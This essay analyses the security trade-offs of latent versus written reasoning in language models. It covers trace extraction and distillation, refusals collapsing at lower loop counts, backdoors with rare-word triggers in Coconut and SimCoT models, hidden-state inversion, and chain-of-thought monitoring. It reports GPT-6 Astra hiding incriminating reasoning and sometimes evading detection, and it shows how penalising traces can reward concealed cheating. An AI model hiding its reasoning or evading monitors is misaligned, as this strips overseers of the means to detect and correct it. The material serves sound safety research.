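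AI companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate distillers, who are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away traffic worth trillions of tokens and what it called meaningful revenue. A company that didn't believe in the threat would have had a good reason to keep the money. But protecting its lead would also be worth a lot to a company, so turning the traffic away is better evidence of sincerity than of the size of the harm.

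The companies' own training experiments offer the nearest thing to a measurement, and they put numbers on the value of exact traces:

| Test of the student | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI: exploiting known flaws (ExploitBench) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI: security tasks (SEC-bench Pro) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

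A gap of 8 to 10 points is substantial, but it didn't hold in every setting. The OpenAI scores are for students with the largest reasoning allowance after light reinforcement learning. With a small allowance, the ExploitBench result reversed, and the student trained on summaries scored higher, at 18.0% against 13.6%.

These results also don't carry over directly to Kimi or Qwen. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training. An incident report can give at least a rough upper limit on the number of outputs. To measure how much the outputs helped, someone would have to retrain the model without them and compare the two versions. Only the accused companies have the data and training recipe to do that, and the result could incriminate them.

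## Direct tests of models that reason in hidden states

The distillers that Anthropic and OpenAI described sought text, even when the companies had hidden or encrypted it. A model that reasoned entirely in hidden states would have no such text to take. Researchers can already test such models, but only small ones. Two detailed security studies from 2026 measured refusals and tampering instead of the three harms that visible traces may cause.

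### The models available, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

The two studies cover four families of models:

| Model | What happens in hidden states | Parameters | Passes or loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, built on GPT-2 | The reasoning between question and answer | 124 million | 3 |
| SimCoT, built on Llama 3.2 | The reasoning between question and answer | 1 and 3 billion | 6 |
| Ouro | Extra computation before each token | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 |
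| Huginn-0125 | Extra computation before each token | 3.5 billion | 32 on average |

Only Coconut and SimCoT replace the written trace. Ouro and Huginn are recurrent-depth models, which can still produce one. In April 2026, Parekh wrote that no commercial system used designs like Coconut.

The closest thing to a deployed case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in the model would make it reveal less of its "thinking". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth in part of the network. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) used the term "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

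OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He put the depth of Astra's computation (the number of sequential steps it requires) "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra runs three or four loops.

Pachocki's reply nearly confirms that Astra loops, but looping doesn't make Astra a latent reasoning model, and there is good evidence that it reasons in text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models can write a long chain of thought before they respond, and that OpenAI monitors Astra's. Attackers in OpenAI's own extraction test also recovered some of Astra's reasoning, so at least some of it was in text. Kahn's explanation that a looped model's only readable output is its final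 answer therefore can't be right for Astra.

Looping is also less exotic than the press coverage suggests. Six days after the launch, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was still calling the accounts of Astra's design "architecture rumors". Elsewhere Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly described model that runs the same 22 layers twice. Each token passes through

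2 × 22 = 44 layers

which is as deep as an ordinary 44-layer network. The small Coconut model has 12 layers and runs them four times before its first word of answer (three latent passes and a final one), a depth of 48. By this measure the two are nearly the same. The important difference for security is that Nanbeige can write down its progress after every 44 layers, while Coconut goes straight from question to answer.

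OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, one of its alignment researchers, attributes this to the model being more capable, not to "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo. Outsiders need details of the architecture to check that. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to disclose enough for outside scientists to judge how much complex reasoning a model could do without showing it in the trace.

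### Refusals weaken when a model runs fewer loops

Whoever runs a recurrent-depth model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops take less computation. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how the number of loops affects safety in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (October 2026). They gave the models 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts at each loop count. They discarded incoherent answers, because rambling about a dangerous subject can look like help, and had another model judge the rest.

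The table shows, in per cent, how often three Ouro models gave real help with harmful requests and what share of 120 grade-school maths problems they solved. The models were trained with four loops. The "Thinking" models had extra training in reasoning.

| Loops | 1.4B, harmful help | 1.4B, maths | 1.4B Thinking, harmful help | 1.4B Thinking, maths | 2.6B Thinking, harmful help | 2.6B Thinking, maths |
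|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.9 | 78.3 | 3.8 | 77.5 | 3.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 71.7 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 3.8 | 78.3 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 70.0 | 20.5 | 69.2 | 5.4 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 27.0 | 43.3 | 62.2 | 30.8 | 34.4 | 51.7 |

With half the loops, the 1.4B Thinking model helped with harmful requests five times as often but still solved 83 maths problems, down from 93. Someone who checked only the maths results might think the reduction in computation was worthwhile.

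The larger model's results are more reassuring. Halving its loops barely changed either figure. Its refusal rate fell substantially only at one loop, where it also lost about a third of its maths ability, so a provider would have little reason to run it that way. Two sizes from one family are too few to show whether bigger models are generally safer in this respect.

Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal disappears sooner than anything else they measured. At one loop, refusal fell further than maths ability in all three models, but the difference was statistically clear only for the 1.4B Thinking model. When they removed layers from two ordinary models, maths ability declined before refusal. Without two of its 28 layers, Qwen3 1.7B kept 89% of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones when refusing, but only 63% of its maths ability.

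Looping itself doesn't seem to have made the models worse at refusing. At full depth, the three Ouro models gave harmful help 3.5% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the complete Qwen3 1.7B. The models were trained differently, so the comparison is rough.

The researchers also looked at why refusals fail. After a single loop, a simple classifier on the hidden state could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as at full depth. So the hidden state encodes whether a request is harmful, but the model doesn't act on that information. They then computed a refusal direction, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in Qwen3 14B.

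Removing this direction from Ouro 1.4B at full depth cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. The direction after one loop was rather different, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 to the full-depth version (1 means identical). Azizi and colleagues think the later loops turn the model's recognition of harm into a refusal by stabilizing this direction.

The evidence for that explanation is uneven. Removing the direction had much less effect on the two Thinking models, where refusals fell from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%. Adding it back at one loop made the 1.4B Thinking model refuse more selectively, but the other two models mostly refused more of everything. The researchers also suggest that the earlier the direction settles, the more of its safety a model keeps. The largest model fits this pattern, but the two smaller ones do not, because the 1.4B Thinking model had the more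 settled direction after one loop and lost more of its refusals.

### Why the loop count becomes a safety setting

Suppose a company tests a looped model at four loops, publishes its refusal rate, and later drops to two loops at busy times. The model's weights haven't changed, so the company may see no need to repeat the safety tests. The published rate would still be correct for four loops, but customers would be using a less safe version at busy times.

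Some looped models stop early when further loops seem unlikely to help. This stopping rule doesn't take harm into account, so it offers no protection. At its earliest-stopping setting, the 1.4B Thinking model used about as many loops on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, averaging 2.44 and 2.40 respectively.

Running fewer loops also makes ordinary jailbreaks more effective. In a separate run with the 2.6B Thinking model, the strongest of three standard jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful help from 8% to 72% at full depth. Dropping to one loop without a jailbreak raised it to 45%, and combining the two raised it to 83%. If a provider sold loop counts as a choice of speeds, an attacker could pick the one at which the model refuses least. This adds less risk for open-weight models, since anyone who controls the loop count can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

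Training can fix much of the problem. Standard safety training corrects the model's output only after the last loop. Azizi and colleagues instead corrected the output after a loop picked at random for each training example. The table compares the methods on Ouro 1.4B, in per cent.

| Safety training added | Harmful help, 1 loop | Harmless requests refused, 1 loop | Harmless requests refused, 2 loops | Harmless requests refused, 4 loops |
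|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 40.0 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 86.5 | 44.9 | 23.6 |
| Random loops | 0.8 | 58.5 | 27.5 | 17.6 |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful help, but at one loop, standard training did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Random-loop training was much better, although the model still refused more harmless requests than before and would be of little use at one loop. Its maths score at full depth didn't change.

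The results on Huginn were clearer. The released model had little safety training and helped with 46% of harmful requests even at full depth, so the researchers trained it themselves. After standard training, the model helped with 3% of harmful requests at 32 loops and 19% at four. After random-loop training, the rate stayed at or below 4% at every depth.

This suggests the weakness is a gap in current training practice, not an unavoidable result of looping. It also isn't unique to looped models, since text-reasoning models have effort settings that can change how they respond to harmful requests. The study provides little evidence on whether removing the trace makes a model safer, because the Ouro Thinking models still write one.

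### Backdoors in Coconut-type models

Parekh's experiments concern backdoors in models that reason without text. An attacker plants a backdoor during training, and the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. The attacker then publishes the tampered model for others to download, which is a different threat from a customer reading traces.

The trigger was a rare word, and the training gave it an internal vector that pushed the model's latent passes toward a wrong answer. Parekh counted a success whenever the trigger made the model get a question wrong that it otherwise got right:

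| Model | Test | Success rate | Accuracy without the trigger, before → after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, 124M | True-or-false logic | 100% | 100% → 99.5% |
| Coconut, 124M | Graph puzzles | 100% | 99.5% → 98.5% |
| SimCoT, 1B | Grade-school maths | 100% | 34% → 34% |
| SimCoT, 3B | Grade-school maths | 99.7% | 50% → 50.5% |

The trigger also worked 94% to 100% of the time on three sets of maths problems not used in the tampering. Some of these rates are based on few questions. The 1B model solved only 9.5% of the hardest set, so there were few correct answers for the trigger to turn wrong.

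Parekh tried five defences on the smallest model: adding noise and taking a majority vote, forcing the model to produce tokens during some latent steps, removing a suspicious direction from the hidden states, pruning parts of the network, and searching for unusual clusters. None reduced the attack's success while keeping accuracy above 95%. Further training on clean data usually left the backdoor in place, unless the learning rate was unusually high.

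Detection went better than the paper's summary suggests. Parekh scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered run gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 3B model, two methods that needed no examples of the trigger scored 0.001 and 0.086. Parekh counts both as failures, but the detector that scored 0.001 ranked the runs almost perfectly in reverse. The tampered runs clustered so tightly that they looked more typical than the clean ones. A defender who knew to flag unusually typical runs would have caught nearly all the tampered ones, at least until attackers adapted.

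A defender can also check for the tampering without running the model. The tampering changes one entry in the table that converts tokens to vectors, so a defender with a trustworthy copy of that table can simply compare the two.

A written trace might have exposed the tampering, which would make backdoors a real drawback of latent reasoning. Parekh didn't plant a matching backdoor in a text-reasoning version of the same model to test this. Attackers can also hijack written reasoning. In an earlier attack that Parekh cites, malicious reasoning steps in the prompt succeeded up to 97% of the time against GPT-4.

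### What people can read from the hidden steps

Latent reasoning hides information from the provider only as long as nobody can decode the vectors. Decoding them requires access to the running model, which ordinary customers don't have. Existing methods recover labels and single words much more easily than a line of reasoning.

Applying a looped model's output layer early shows what the model would write at that point. After one loop, 96% of the 2.6B Thinking model's answers to harmful prompts were coherent text. But these are the answers a shallower model would give, and they don't show what the later loops do. Random-loop training may make this kind of reading easier. At one loop, it raised Huginn's share of well-formed answers from 12% to 96%.

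The classifier that detected harmful requests after one loop recovers much less information. It shows only whether a request is harmful, and whoever runs the model can already read the prompt.

Parekh's graph puzzles show that decoding latent reasoning one step at a time can be misleading. In the tampered runs, applying the output layer to each latent vector separately gave the correct answer at every step, but the model's final answer was always wrong. A monitor that relied on those readings would have missed the tampering. Parekh's trained classifier detected it, but could provide no other information about a run.

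There is evidence from ordinary models that hidden states can hold specific facts. Wang cites work in which classifiers recovered a model's correct picture of a situation even when the model's output was biased, and other work in which a model retrieved an intermediate fact internally before writing it. The second finding is more relevant to privacy, because a model comparing two patients' ages may retrieve a birth date in the same way. Wang treats evidence from classifiers alone as only suggestive, since a hidden state can contain information that the model does not use.

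Neither Parekh nor Azizi and colleagues tried to recover private records or dangerous instructions from the vectors. It would be harder than searching a trace. A nine-digit social security number carries

log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30 bits

and a yes-or-no classifier yields at most one. An auditor might train a separate ten-way classifier for each digit, but would have to decide in advance what to look for. A written trace can turn up a secret that nobody thought to check.

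### Copying and privacy

Kahn writes that obscuring part of a model's reasoning can make the model harder to distill, but offers no experiment. The claim is plausible because someone copying the model can't train on text that doesn't exist. But it compares latent reasoning with readable traces, and providers already hide their traces.

Neither of the two security studies trained a student on a latent model's answers or hidden states, or audited its answers for private data, so neither measured the central comparison, H − L. Measuring it for distillation would require two equally capable teachers, one with a hidden trace and one with latent reasoning, and identical students trained on what an outsider could get from each. Copying from hidden states matters less in practice, because a rival with enough access to record them will often have the weights too.

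The developer of a latent model may also have written reasoning traces to protect. Coconut and SimCoT both learn from written reasoning, so a company using either method would still have that training text, even though the finished model never writes out its reasoning.

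## Latent reasoning compared with hidden text, harm by harm

The security case for latent reasoning is that the model writes no reasoning text that could leak. Customers can't trick the model into copying out a trace, developers can't accidentally publish one in a session log, courts can't order the provider to hand one over, and thieves who break into the provider's servers won't find one. A hidden text trace, by contrast, has to be kept secret wherever anyone stores a copy.

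Few people have made this argument in print. Kahn made part of it, about copying, in an article on GPT-6 Astra. Papers on latent models tend to present efficiency as the attraction and the missing text as a problem. Parekh says Coconut uses 14 to 30 times fewer tokens than written reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a paper on detecting misaligned reasoning in latent models, attributes the safety concerns to the lack of human-readable reasoning.

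The argument for latent reasoning is most persuasive for flaws that nobody has found yet. The July campaign against OpenAI and the later compaction gap both depended on a model still being able to read the trace. A provider whose models reason in text has to find each such gap before attackers do.

### What each arrangement leaves exposed

The table shows what an attacker gains beyond what the answer already reveals. "Well-protected hidden text" means a trace with no summary, protected by extraction defences as good as those OpenAI reported in November.

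| Harm | Visible trace | Summary | Well-protected hidden text | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Measured: about 4 more successes per 100 attacks | Unknown | Inferred: almost nothing | Inferred: nothing from text. Unknown: whether refusals hold up |
| Private data, read by a customer | Measured: 3–49% of replies leak it only in the trace | Unknown: how much survives summarising | Inferred: under 1% of attempts | Inferred: nothing from text. Unknown: whether answers leak more |
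| Private data, taken from stored records | Inferred: same as hidden text | Inferred: same as hidden text | Inferred: about 9% of the exposed items | Unknown: depends on whether anyone stores the vectors |
| Dangerous detail | Measured: 14–33% of DeepSeek-R1's replies to jailbreak prompts | Unknown | Inferred: under 1% of attempts | Inferred: nothing from text. Unknown: whether answers contain more |
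| Distillation | Measured: usually the best student scores | Measured: 8 to 10 points lower on software and security tasks, close in mathematics | Measured: 5 to 8 points below inversion with summaries, in mathematics and science | Inferred: same as hidden text |

None of the entries in the last column are measurements, because the studies of latent models tested other things. The inferences about the missing reasoning text itself are fairly safe. The unknowns all concern how the model's other behaviour might change.

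The summary column also matters for comparisons with real products, because most large American providers show summaries. A latent model has no trace to summarise, so it could look safer than today's products simply because its customers see less. A provider can get that part of the benefit by switching off its summaries.

### A ceiling on what removing the text can prevent

Latent reasoning can prevent only extractions that would otherwise have worked, so the share of attempts it prevents can't exceed the attackers' success rate. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra's original defences, attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts and reasoning about the current request in 22.9%. With GPT-6.2 Astra's updated defences, those rates fell to 0.2% and 0.9%.

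The real benefit is usually lower, because many traces contain nothing harmful. For private data, let e be the extraction rate, t the share of replies with a trace-only leak, and a the share with a leak in the answer. Let a′ be the share of answers that leak once the reasoning is latent. If extraction works equally often whether or not the trace contains a secret, then

H − L = e · t + (a − a′)

Otroshi Shahreza measured t at 22% for Qwen3 8B. Combining this figure with OpenAI's extraction rates is only an illustration, since the measurements come from different models. With e at 54.0%, the first term is 11.9 percentage points. With e at 0.2%, it is 0.044 points, or about 4 replies in 10,000.

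The second term could easily be larger. Turning on written reasoning cut the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked private data by 13 points, from 55% to 42%. This drop is about 300 times the 0.044 points that removing a well-protected trace could save. If switching to latent reasoning lost even a small part of that improvement, it would expose more private data than it protected.

### Why the ceiling could be higher in practice

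OpenAI's figures are success rates per attempt in a test, but a real attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes about 350 of them at a 0.2% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most when the attacker wants one particular secret and the provider doesn't notice the repeated attempts. Account bans and limits lower the attacker's chances, but the test rate doesn't include their effect.

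A success rate measured on one day also leaves out gaps that open later. The compaction gap stayed open for about two months after its discovery. Suppose that a gap of this length opened once a year and let attackers succeed at the old rate of 54%, with attempts spread evenly over the year. The average success rate would be

(10/12) × 0.2% + (2/12) × 54% ≈ 9.2%

Removing the text could then prevent about 9 successes per 100 attempts instead of 0.2. The gap's frequency and severity are invented, but the calculation shows why a provider shouldn't treat 0.2% as its long-term risk. I think this is the best quantitative argument for latent reasoning, but it assumes that a latent system would have no comparable gaps, which depends on what happens to the vectors.

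### Jailbreaks once the trace is hidden

Whether the reasoning is hidden text or latent, an attacker sees only the model's answer or refusal. AutoRAN succeeded in 285 of 308 attacks without seeing the target's reasoning, and there is no obvious reason those attacks would fail if the target reasoned in vectors instead of text.

Latent reasoning probably wouldn't stop forged reasoning from working either, since a latent model still reads the user's message as text, and H-CoT also succeeded against models that write no trace. A model trained never to write reasoning might be less likely to mistake forged reasoning for its own, since style mattered so much in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, but that needs testing.

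Panfilov and colleagues note that an attacker can also replay old reasoning blocks, inserting them into a conversation to fabricate a history, for example one in which the model had already decided to comply. A latent model could have the same weakness if its provider sent its vectors to customers in similar blocks. Tying each block to the conversation it came from makes this attack harder for both kinds of model.

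That leaves little harm for latent reasoning to prevent, and switching to it could weaken refusals. OpenAI credited part of o1's improved safety to the model's written reasoning about safety rules, and it is unknown whether latent reasoning would work as well. For a well-protected model, one extra harmful reply per 100 jailbreak attempts would probably do more harm than removing the text would prevent.

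### Can anyone turn the vectors back into text?

Removing the reasoning text protects private data only if the latent vectors don't reveal it. Researchers have shown that the internal states of ordinary language models can reveal the input almost word for word.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a program that recovers a GPT-2 prompt from the leaked states that the model's last layer produces for each token. The program works one token at a time. It starts with an arbitrary input vector and adjusts it until the state GPT-2 produces nearly matches the leaked one, then picks the real token that fits best.

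With the most thorough settings, the program recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly, taking about half a minute per token. Most errors involved common function words, and the program recovered content words almost perfectly. This is bad for privacy because content words include names and diagnoses. The program could also detect its errors without the original prompt, because a wrong token produced a much larger mismatch with the leaked states.

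An earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues explains why this is possible. Under conditions that GPT-2 meets, two different prompts never produce the same set of states. If H(x) is the table of states for prompt x, then

H(x) = H(x′) only if x = x′

The states therefore contain enough information to identify the prompt, and the remaining problem is finding it efficiently. In a comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues' program, which tests real tokens throughout the search, recovered all 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token.

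Those prompts were short and the model was small. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that were right with the share of the original tokens that were recovered.) A leak at that level would reveal most of a patient's consultation.

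Both of these attacks need the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model. But Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate states into text, using only states from prompts they already knew. It scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. They tried four defences, including adding noise and reducing numerical precision, and none stopped this attack without making the original model much less useful.

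None of these experiments used a latent reasoning model. The attackers had a state for every token of the prompt, whereas Coconut produces only three latent vectors between the question and the answer. Even one of these vectors has room for a secret, since its 768 numbers hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, and a social security number takes about 30. But training shapes the vectors to help produce the answer, so they may not keep a record that isn't needed for the answer.

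*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that training doesn't supervise the latent vectors directly. They don't have to match written steps, so an attacker may get less information from them than from a written trace, or may find that information harder to interpret.

If an attacker could recover the full prompt from the vectors, though, they could learn more than a reasoning trace would show. In the hospital example, the trace revealed one other patient's number, but the prompt contained all three people's records.

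### Would the vectors have to leave the model?

An outside attacker can't invert vectors that stay inside the provider's machines, so the security of latent reasoning depends on whether the provider has to store the vectors or send them anywhere.

Providers already store internal states for text-reasoning models. As a model writes, it keeps vectors for every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache covers the prompt as well as the reasoning. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to reconstruct a user's input from a stolen cache. One uses the model's weights to calculate the input from the cache, another compares the cache with those of candidate inputs, and the third gets the model to repeat what the cache contains.

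The third method is the most worrying for latent reasoning because the model that produced the vectors decodes them for the attacker. If a latent model can describe its own earlier states in words, an attacker who can replay those states may be able to extract them much as they would text. Whether latent models can do this accurately is unknown. Moving the vectors to a weaker model, as Panfilov and colleagues did with encrypted text, should be much harder, since a model with different weights can't be expected to interpret them correctly.

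Sharing a cache between customers creates another leak. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that a customer can send a guess at someone else's prompt and see whether the service reuses existing work, which would confirm the guess. Keeping each customer's cache separate prevents this but loses much of the work saved by sharing. There are better defences against stolen caches. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes one that scrambles the cache reversibly and reportedly reduces reconstructions to noise, with little loss of speed or accuracy. These risks and defences apply to both kinds of reasoning, so they don't favour either.

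Latent reasoning might help against another attack the survey describes, which targets models running on a local machine. The attacker infers the tokens by watching which entries the model looks up in its table of token vectors. Coconut skips this lookup during its latent passes, so the attack would recover the prompt and the answer but nothing in between.

Conversations with several turns are harder to deal with. A latent model could need its earlier vectors to continue its work, just as a text-reasoning model needs its earlier trace. The provider would have three options:

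- It could delete the vectors after each answer, which is safest but makes the model redo any work it needs again.
- It could store them on its own servers, where a thief might take them and a court might demand them.
- It could encrypt them and send them to the customer, as providers now do with text, which brings back the problem of replayed blocks.

Latent reasoning would also cost more to store than text. In the Llama 3 model that Dong and colleagues used, each state is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so the median trace from GPT-5.4 mini, at roughly 2,500 tokens, takes up about 10 kilobytes, less than two such vectors. A provider therefore has some reason to delete the vectors, although one with many latent passes to save might prefer to send them to customers.

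A provider that deletes hidden traces soon after use gets much of the protection that latent reasoning would give against subpoenas and breaches, without changing its model. The prompts and answers are a bigger problem, because they remain readable under latent reasoning. In the published logs that Panfilov and colleagues studied, removing the traces would have protected only about 9% of the private items from real users, because the rest also appeared in the visible conversation. That share could be different in a breach of a provider's own servers, but a thief would still find every prompt the provider had kept.

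### Copying a model that never writes its reasoning

A rival can copy from a teacher's answers even if the teacher never wrote a trace. The version of Trace Inversion without summaries needs only questions and answers, which the rival can still collect when the teacher reasons in vectors. When Zhang and colleagues used the weak surrogate against R1, the invented traces overlapped with the real ones only slightly less without summaries (49 out of 100, compared with 53 with them), though the students learned noticeably less.

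The answers themselves often contain worked solutions. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher and someone trying to copy the model might both request. Leaving out steps would make the proof worse for both. The developer of a latent reasoning model would face the same trade-off whenever a customer asked for an explanation, a proof or a program.

Latent reasoning does protect exact traces, which seem valuable in some areas. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores from OpenAI's security experiment both before and after reinforcement learning. With the largest reasoning allowance, the gap between students trained on full traces and those trained on summaries changed as follows:

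| Test | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 6.4 points | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro | 11.8 points | 7.8 points |

Reinforcement learning narrowed one gap and widened the other, so someone copying a model can't count on it to make up for missing traces in security work. These traces are worth keeping secret, but strong extraction defences already provide most of that protection. If each successful attempt yields one trace, collecting the 10,000 examples that Zhang and colleagues used would take about 18,500 attempts at a success rate of 54.0% and 5 million at 0.2%. A company with thousands of accounts might still try, but a campaign that large would be expensive and conspicuous. Latent reasoning would mainly help when someone finds a new weakness in those defences.

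With an open-weight model, latent reasoning removes the text but gives outsiders every vector. Anyone who runs the model can record its states and train a student to reproduce them, for instance by minimising

loss = average of ‖h_student − h_teacher‖²

after converting the student's states to the same size as the teacher's. Each latent step then provides hundreds or thousands of target numbers, where a written token provides one choice from a vocabulary. SimCoT's training already uses a related idea, since it distils written reasoning into vectors. Copying the weights would usually be easier, but a developer might want to build a smaller model or one with a different design, and the vectors could help with that.

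### What the provider can no longer read

Latent reasoning also takes away the text that a provider can scan for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model.

The main argument for relying on reasoning traces for oversight comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do before it produces a token. On a hard enough task, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so an overseer who reads the trace can see part of the process that leads to the model's actions. On easier tasks, the model often writes down its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. The paper calls this visibility an opportunity that developers could lose, and lists latent reasoning among the threats to it.

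Training can also destroy it. Suppose a model earns 1 point for cheating on a task and an average of 0.6 for attempting it honestly, and that a developer deducts 1 point whenever the trace mentions cheating:

| Behaviour | Points for the task | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

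Lowering a model's reward when its trace shows cheating makes honesty score higher than open cheating, but cheating that doesn't appear in the trace scores highest. If the model can cheat on a task without writing out the steps, this training may teach it to hide the cheating rather than stop. Partly for this reason, OpenAI did not train o1's trace to follow the company's policies.

The same concern applies less strongly to privacy training, because a model can learn to leave out a social security number without learning to conceal why it is doing something. Puerto and colleagues improved privacy scores by up to 51.9 percentage points with this kind of training. Their method reduces accuracy somewhat, but the provider can still read the trace.

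The newest measurements suggest written traces are already becoming less useful for oversight. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model controls what its trace contains better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

This makes some of OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may be right that this is a sign of better alignment, but if the monitor relied partly on the traces, a model that wrote less incriminating text would also have received fewer flags.

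OpenAI now checks for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Inside the company, its monitoring also covers the reasoning traces. OpenAI wants auditing methods that don't depend on the trace as well, and a provider of a latent model would need those from the start.

Some of them would use the vectors directly, as *Ulterior Motives* tries to do. This creates a privacy problem if the provider wants outsiders to help, because sending vectors instead of text doesn't make the data anonymous. One attacker Dong and colleagues consider is an outside auditor who receives internal states for safety checks and secretly reconstructs users' prompts from them.

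### Are traces too unreliable to miss?

A supporter of latent reasoning could reply that written traces never gave a full account of a model's reasoning, so removing them loses less than it seems to. There is good evidence for the first claim. Wang argues that the written trace shows only part of what happens in the hidden states, and Parekh cites a 2025 Anthropic finding that frontier reasoning models concealed their reasoning 75% of the time.

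That figure comes from a test in which researchers put a hint to the answer in the question and checked whether the trace showed that the model had used it. A model can use a hint without working anything out, so the trace contributes little to the answer. Wang accepts that traces are more useful for monitoring when the harmful behaviour requires complex steps. Planning a long cyberattack fits that description better than copying an answer from a hint does.

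A trace can also be useful even if it usually leaves things out. Suppose it reveals a certain kind of misbehaviour only 25% of the time, and the model misbehaves in this way ten times. The chance that at least one of the ten traces reveals it is

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%

A provider that scans millions of traces could therefore detect a common problem even if each trace is unreliable evidence. The calculation assumes that each trace has an independent chance of revealing the problem. If a model never wrote about a certain kind of misbehaviour, reading more traces would not reveal it.

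I think the reply is right that a clean trace proves little, but it doesn't justify giving up the traces that do reveal something. How much a provider would lose also depends on how long the model works without writing. The small Coconut model does little unwritten work in its three latent passes, going through 48 layers before its answer, but with 300 passes it would go through 3,612. A model that worked that long without writing could do much of the planning that an ordinary model has to write down.
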